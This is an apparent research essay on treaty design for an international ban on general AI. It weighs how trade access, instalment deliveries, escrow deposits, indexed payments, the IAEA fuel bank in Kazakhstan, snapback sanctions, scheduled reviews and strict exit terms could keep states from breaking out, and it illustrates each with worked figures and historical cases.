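Inducements can also grow stronger over time. Exporters build factories to serve the coalition's markets, a finance ministry gets used to a yearly payment, and patients come to expect a diagnostic service that runs abroad. Each would make leaving more painful than it was when the government signed. Even if the government was indifferent to the benefit at first, 15 years later no party might be able to win an election by promising to give it up.

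This growth could offset much of the temptation to cheat. In the linked example, the ban fails in the sixth year if the gain from cheating on AI grows by 5% a year and trade stays constant. If the trade at stake grew by 2% a year, the ban would last until the eleventh year, and at 4%, until the 29th. As before, members who could foresee the date would cheat earlier, but nobody could know these growth rates well enough to calculate it.

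Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why dependence can deepen. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join, while the alternatives stay small and inefficient. Economies of scale have a similar effect in other industries. The gains that make integration attractive therefore also make leaving expensive.

The same dependence gives countries a reason to protect themselves. In the simplest version of the model, each country expects the dominant power to exploit it, so it subsidises its own payment system and restricts use of the global one until it has cut itself off completely. They all end up worse off than if nobody had used coercion or guarded against it. The dominant power can do better by committing to limit its demands, which gives others less reason to leave. Under an AI ban, dependence would probably grow for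 longer if suppliers used it only to enforce the ban.

How strongly trade binds a country also depends on its size. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) simulated the end of trade between every pair of 80 economies. In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if trade with the United States ended, while the United States would lose about 1% or less in each case. The United States would lose proportionally less than its partner in all 79 of its pairs, and China would in all of its pairs except the one with the United States.

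The simulation measures the loss if trade stopped today, before prices had time to adjust. These figures probably overstate the permanent loss, because countries would find more alternatives over the following years. But Bhattathiripad and Veetil found that the imbalance between countries was stable from year to year, which is some evidence that a small economy's dependence on a large one doesn't fade quickly by itself.

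Dependence on AI can also work against a ban. Barnett warns that as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraint will become more visible. Investors who paid for data centres expecting further progress will want it, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. A ban that lets people keep using existing systems reduces this pressure. Even so, people who rely on a medical tool might support the ban if leaving it would mean losing the tool, but oppose it if they thought general AI would provide a better one.

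Trade access is the inducement most likely to strengthen, at least for small and medium-sized economies that sell much of their output to coalition members. Access to the members' payment systems could be an even stronger inducement. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies control 80% to 90% or more of the global financial services that many countries use. China's participation would matter because a country that left the ban could otherwise turn to Chinese systems.

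Access to hosted tool AI could become a stronger reason to stay in the ban over time if the tools keep improving and nobody can copy them. Supplying chips probably keeps a member about as dependent as before, because each delivery mostly replaces old hardware. Model weights and training become hardly any stronger as reasons to stay, because a member that leaves keeps both.

Governments build cash payments into their budgets, but a fixed payment shrinks relative to a growing economy. If the economy grows by 3% a year, the payment's share of it halves in about 23 years. A coalition could link payments to economic growth, but those providing the money would then have to pay more each year.

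A defence commitment can become more valuable as the recipient's army comes to rely on the guarantor's intelligence and equipment. If the threat faded, the commitment would lose value, but the recipient would also lose its main reason to want general AI. If only the guarantor thought the threat had faded, the recipient would still be afraid and would have less reason to trust the guarantee.

None of these benefits seems likely to make the United States or China much more dependent on staying in the ban. Their economies are too large for most partners to hurt badly, and both governments are trying to replace what they now buy from each other.

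## Treaty terms meant to make inducements last

Negotiators could try to write treaty terms that make inducements last longer. Recipients need protection in case suppliers stop delivering, and suppliers need it in case recipients take a benefit and then leave the treaty. Most of the available terms mainly help one side.

| Term | What it guards against | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in instalments | A member absorbs the benefit and leaves | Supplier |
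| Deposits | The temptation to cheat grows | Whichever side did not pay the deposit |
| Indexed benefits | The benefit falls behind the temptation | Recipient |
| Assured supply | Suppliers lose interest or cut a member off unfairly | Recipient |
| Automatic penalties | Governments lose the will to punish a breach | Supplier |
| Scheduled renegotiation | Changes that nobody foresaw, such as new substitutes | Both |
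| Strict exit terms | A member leaves with what could help it break out | Supplier |

### Delivery in instalments

If a supplier delivers a benefit in parts, each after inspectors have confirmed compliance, a member that leaves keeps only what has already arrived. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea had to satisfy IAEA inspectors before it received the key nuclear components of its promised reactors, but the deal collapsed before that stage.

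Suppose a coalition promises a member $50 billion of equipment in ten yearly deliveries of $5 billion. Leaving the deliveries aside, the member would gain a net $13 billion by breaking out. If its annual discount factor is 0.9, waiting a year to break out costs it $1.3 billion, while the next delivery is worth $4.5 billion today. The member therefore waits until it has collected all ten deliveries, then breaks out.

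Deliveries of $1.5 billion a year would also be enough to keep the member waiting, and the same $50 billion would then last 33 years. This slower schedule makes compliance last longer but makes joining less attractive, because it is worth only $13 billion to the member at signing, compared with $29 billion for the faster one.

Instalments work best for goods that wear out, because deliveries can continue indefinitely. Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap world production of AI chips, so that members could replace old chips and expand modestly but not stockpile them. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

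### Deposits

A deposit is money that a member places in escrow when it joins and forfeits if it breaks the ban. In the earlier example, cheating brings a gain of 40 and a later loss of only 27, so a deposit of more than 13 would make cheating a net loss. If the holder took a year to confirm the breach and seize the money, the deposit would have to exceed 14.4, because the member discounts later losses.

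If the temptation doubles from 40 to 80 while the loss stays at 27, the shortfall grows from 13 to 53. The deposit must cover the whole increase, so it has to roughly quadruple. A member that had paid in 14 would have to add more than 39, just when it was most tempted to cheat. The deposit would also have to exceed 53 if the temptation stayed at 40 but the member thought it had a 50% chance of never being caught.

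A large deposit can deter states from joining. In the example, the ban is worth 3 a year to a member. If the member thinks there is a 5% chance each year of losing its deposit unfairly, it would lose 0.7 a year on average with a deposit of 14. With a deposit of 54, it would lose 2.7 a year on average, nearly as much as it gains from the ban.

These figures assume that the member values the deposit in full. But if the ban has no end date, the member may not expect to get the money back, and would then lose only the interest by cheating. At 4% a year, the interest on a deposit of 14 is worth about 5 today, so the deposit would have to be more than 36 to deter cheating. The coalition could avoid this problem by returning each deposit after a few years in exchange for a new one. It could also accept assets that the member keeps using, such as AI chips placed in a third country. Patell and Guest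 mention this option, as do Scher and colleagues.

The other members could hold the deposit, but the depositor might suspect them of inventing a breach to keep it. A central bank in a neutral country or an international institution would be easier to trust. When Iran and the United States settled the hostage crisis in 1981, Iran put $1 billion into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank to pay American claims against it, and promised to top the account up whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid many claims, but in the 1990s Iran let the balance stay below the minimum. A coalition that needed larger deposits as the temptation to break the ban grew could easily have the same trouble.

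A powerful state might recover its deposit by threatening the holder with sanctions or force. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, much of it at a clearing house in Belgium. Belgium later resisted plans to use the money for Ukraine, partly because it feared Russian lawsuits and retaliation. The coalition could divide a deposit among several holders. Even so, if the member expected to recover 40% of it, a deposit meant to cover a shortfall of 13 would have to be about 22. The United States shouldn't be able to deposit its own government bonds, because it could refuse to pay the holder who seized them.

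A deposit, whoever held it, would not deter a state that expected general AI to put that state beyond anyone's reach. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that the AI itself might punish defectors. If states publicly agreed that defectors should lose more than they gained, a superintelligence that shared human values might refuse to reward the government that built it in breach of a treaty. This would do little to deter a government that expected its AI to obey it, as most governments planning a breakout presumably would.

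### Benefits that grow with tool AI

Suppliers could promise each member a fixed share of the income or computing power from tool AI, so that the benefit grows with the industry. A growing payment can start lower than a fixed payment of the same present value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payment that starts at 0.8 next year and grows by 5% a year is worth about 13 today, as much as a fixed payment of about 1.45 a year. But the growing payment overtakes the fixed one in its fourteenth year and keeps rising, which gives the supplier a stronger reason to stop paying.

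Indexed payments may fall short even if they grow as fast as the temptation. Suppose the temptation of 40 grows by 5% a year, as the payments do. After one year it is 42 and the shortfall is 15, but the payments are worth only about 13.7. Because the loss of 27 does not grow, the shortfall grows by a larger percentage than the temptation does. Payments growing at 5% could cover the shortfall permanently only if they were worth 40 at the start, which would require a first payment of about 2.45 instead of 0.8.

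Both sides would also have to trust the index. In 2005 Argentina issued securities that paid out when its economy grew fast enough. It later changed how it measured growth and made no payment for 2013, and in 2023 an English court ruled that it owed investors about €1.3 billion. Under an AI ban, inspectors would already measure how much members' large data centres were used, so the coalition would have a figure it could use as an index that no supplier compiled alone. But computing use is a rough guide to the value of tool AI, and it may not track the temptation to build general AI at all.

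### Assured supply and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A member that fears an unfair cut-off would be safer with several suppliers. If each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of stopping in a given year, and any one could meet the member's needs, the chance that all three stop is 1 in 8,000. Governments often act together, so the true chance would be higher. For AI chips, several independent suppliers would also require more factories in more countries, which would increase the risk of breakout. Having more suppliers also makes it harder to punish a member that cheats. If each of the three is independently 90% likely to stop selling to a cheat, the chance that all three do so is only 73%.

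An international stock could protect members without new factories. The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for ordinary power reactors, at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Governments and other donors initially pledged $150 million to set it up and run it. Russia keeps another reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, under an arrangement the IAEA approved.

A state can draw on the IAEA's fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted fuel supplies to a power plant and the state can't buy fuel elsewhere. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and its board must not be considering any problem with the state's inspections. The state also needs a comprehensive inspection agreement that covers the fuel. The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions, which the board has approved in advance. The state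 pays the full cost of restocking the bank, and can't enrich the fuel further or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees.

These rules help a state whose suppliers have dropped it for political reasons but exclude one that has obstructed inspectors, which addresses a problem that having several suppliers makes worse. They also let a state keep its right to make its own fuel. That probably made the fuel bank easier to accept, but it limits how much the bank can do to stop enrichment plants from spreading.

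The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant's operator, no country has asked the bank for fuel since it opened in December 2019. The commercial market may have met demand, or the reserve may have discouraged suppliers from cutting off fuel for political reasons. No one has tested whether the IAEA could deliver during a crisis. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the fuel would have to cross other countries, most likely Russia or China.

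A reserve of AI chips would be more dangerous than one of low-enriched uranium. The chips would be ready to train a banned model, whereas the uranium must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb. A year's replacements for ten states like the one in the earlier example would be 200,000 chips, twice as many as that state owned, and the country hosting the reserve could seize them. The coalition could reduce the danger by storing the chips in several countries, without the networking equipment they need to work together. Stored chips usually become outdated, but these would stay useful for longer because the draft agreement bans research into better AI chips.

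### Penalties that return automatically

Governments that must vote to punish a breach may decide that punishment isn't worth it. In the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can also veto new sanctions. The 2015 Iran deal got around this with snapback, the automatic return of sanctions described earlier. After a complaint, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions.

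Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Three weeks later, on 19 September 2025, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The three governments had offered to delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. But their right to use snapback expired in October, so without an extension they had to use it before then or lose it. An AI ban with no end date could avoid such a deadline by giving its automatic penalties no end date either.

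The sanctions returned in law, but governments still had to enforce them. Russia and China say that the snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that a year later the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair and could do no work. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* reports that the Council had authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions but never approved its members. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Iran also responded to the snapback by saying it would suspend a new arrangement to restart inspections, so the penalty may have made its nuclear programme harder to monitor.

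States also need to agree on who can trigger the penalty. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and 13 Council members rejected its notice as invalid, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. Russia and China argued similarly in 2025 that the European governments had lost the right to use it through their own violations. An AI treaty could limit the right to members in good standing, but someone other than the accused would then have to decide which members qualified.

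In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Snapback could fix this by making penalties take effect unless the Council agreed unanimously to lift them. Each country could then trigger penalties against the other by making a false accusation, but requiring a report from the technical inspectors first would reduce that danger.

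Recipients would need a different kind of automatic penalty for suppliers that miss deliveries. If any missed delivery released recipients from the ban, a commercial dispute could restart the race to general AI. It would be safer to make suppliers pay deposits too, and to compensate recipients from those deposits.

### Scheduled renegotiation

Negotiators can't foresee how much tool AI will be worth in 20 years or who will gain most from the ban. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains but learn from experience. The greater this uncertainty, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate. Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because states then learn little about how well it is working. Koremenos finds the same kind of uncertainty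 in the NPT, whose original 25-year term fits the model.

In the linked example, the AI ban and the trade agreement together fail after five years if the gain from cheating on AI grows by 5% a year. A review after three years would come in time, because the total gain from cheating would have risen only from 43 to 49.3, and an extra benefit of 0.7 a year would restore the original slack. If reviews came every five years, as they do under the NPT, members would meet just as the treaty was failing.

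The draft agreement schedules a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues think reviews may need to be more frequent. All members could attend, but only the Executive Council could change the text. Small recipients could complain that their benefits had lost value but could not block an amendment or insist on one, so the reviews would do little to protect them.

Reviews can also show a member that it is losing out. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that favour one party, though nobody knows which at first. Either party can leave at any time, and both learn who is favoured as disputes arise. Vague terms may delay a departure by slowing this learning. Frequent reviews could hasten a departure unless they also improved the terms.

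States may seek to renegotiate before the scheduled date. Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that states reopen investment treaties when they learn more about their legal and political consequences, particularly through arbitration. A member of an AI ban that lost a dispute over chip deliveries would probably want to renegotiate straight away.

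The coalition could reduce the danger of reopening the treaty by renegotiating only the benefits and leaving the ban permanent. It would also have to settle what happens if talks fail. If the old benefits lapsed, suppliers could refuse to agree until they won concessions. If the benefits continued, recipients would be safer, and suppliers would have to negotiate to provide less.

### What a state must do to leave

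A member of the NPT can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal on these grounds. According to the Tehran Times article *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, they repeated the complaints about attacks and inspections and also argued that Iran had not received the peaceful benefits the treaty promised. Suppliers that break their promises therefore weaken a member's reason to stay and also give it an argument for leaving.

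Under the NPT, a state that withdraws doesn't have to return the technology it received. North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 led to proposals to change this. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve the right to demand their nuclear material and equipment back if a recipient ended or broke its inspection agreement. American law has required a similar right in most cooperation agreements since 1978. But a supplier would struggle to recover a reactor that had run for years, because parts of it would be highly radioactive, and it couldn't take back the training it had provided. AI chips are much easier to move, although the owner would still have to hand them over.

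Like the NPT, the draft AI agreement lets each member decide when its supreme interests are in danger, but it makes leaving much harder. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, even those it owned before joining. After leaving, it would still face the sabotage or force that the draft allows against any state trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

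Under the exit rule, a state that left would forfeit its AI hardware. At the drafters' price of about $500,000 for 16 processors, a state with 100,000 would lose about $3 billion of hardware. But the chips would be on its own territory, so a government planning a breakout could keep them and refuse to let anyone in. Scher and colleagues suggest that worried members could add mutual killswitches, which would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. A government that kept its chips could then still lose the use of them, unless it had secretly removed the switch. The killswitches would also let either government cripple the other's AI services during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

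Strict exit terms can keep members in but also deter states from joining. Suppose a state gains 10 from membership if it turns out well, and loses 30 by staying in if it turns out badly. If the state can leave freely, it loses nothing when membership turns out badly. The table shows what joining is worth on average.

| Chance that membership turns out badly | Free exit | Exit costs 20 | Exit costs 50 |
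|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 7 | 1 | −2 |

With an exit cost of 20, the state joins in both cases but leaves if membership turns out badly. With an exit cost of 50, it would stay even if membership turned out badly, but it never signs if it sees a 30% chance of that outcome. Strict terms could also prolong the first negotiation, for the reason Fearon gives about long-lasting agreements.

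North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, even though the treaty is easy to leave. This suggests that strict exit terms aren't always necessary, but most NPT members had little interest in building a bomb.

The draft's chip rule would probably do little to discourage most countries from joining, because countries that stayed out would lose their large clusters too. A coalition could also make the rule easier to accept by paying a fair price for the chips it took.

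The United States and China are in a different position, because the coalition could not take their chips if they had never joined. If they expected the exit terms to bind them, they would have a strong reason not to sign. Otherwise, the terms would do little to keep them in.
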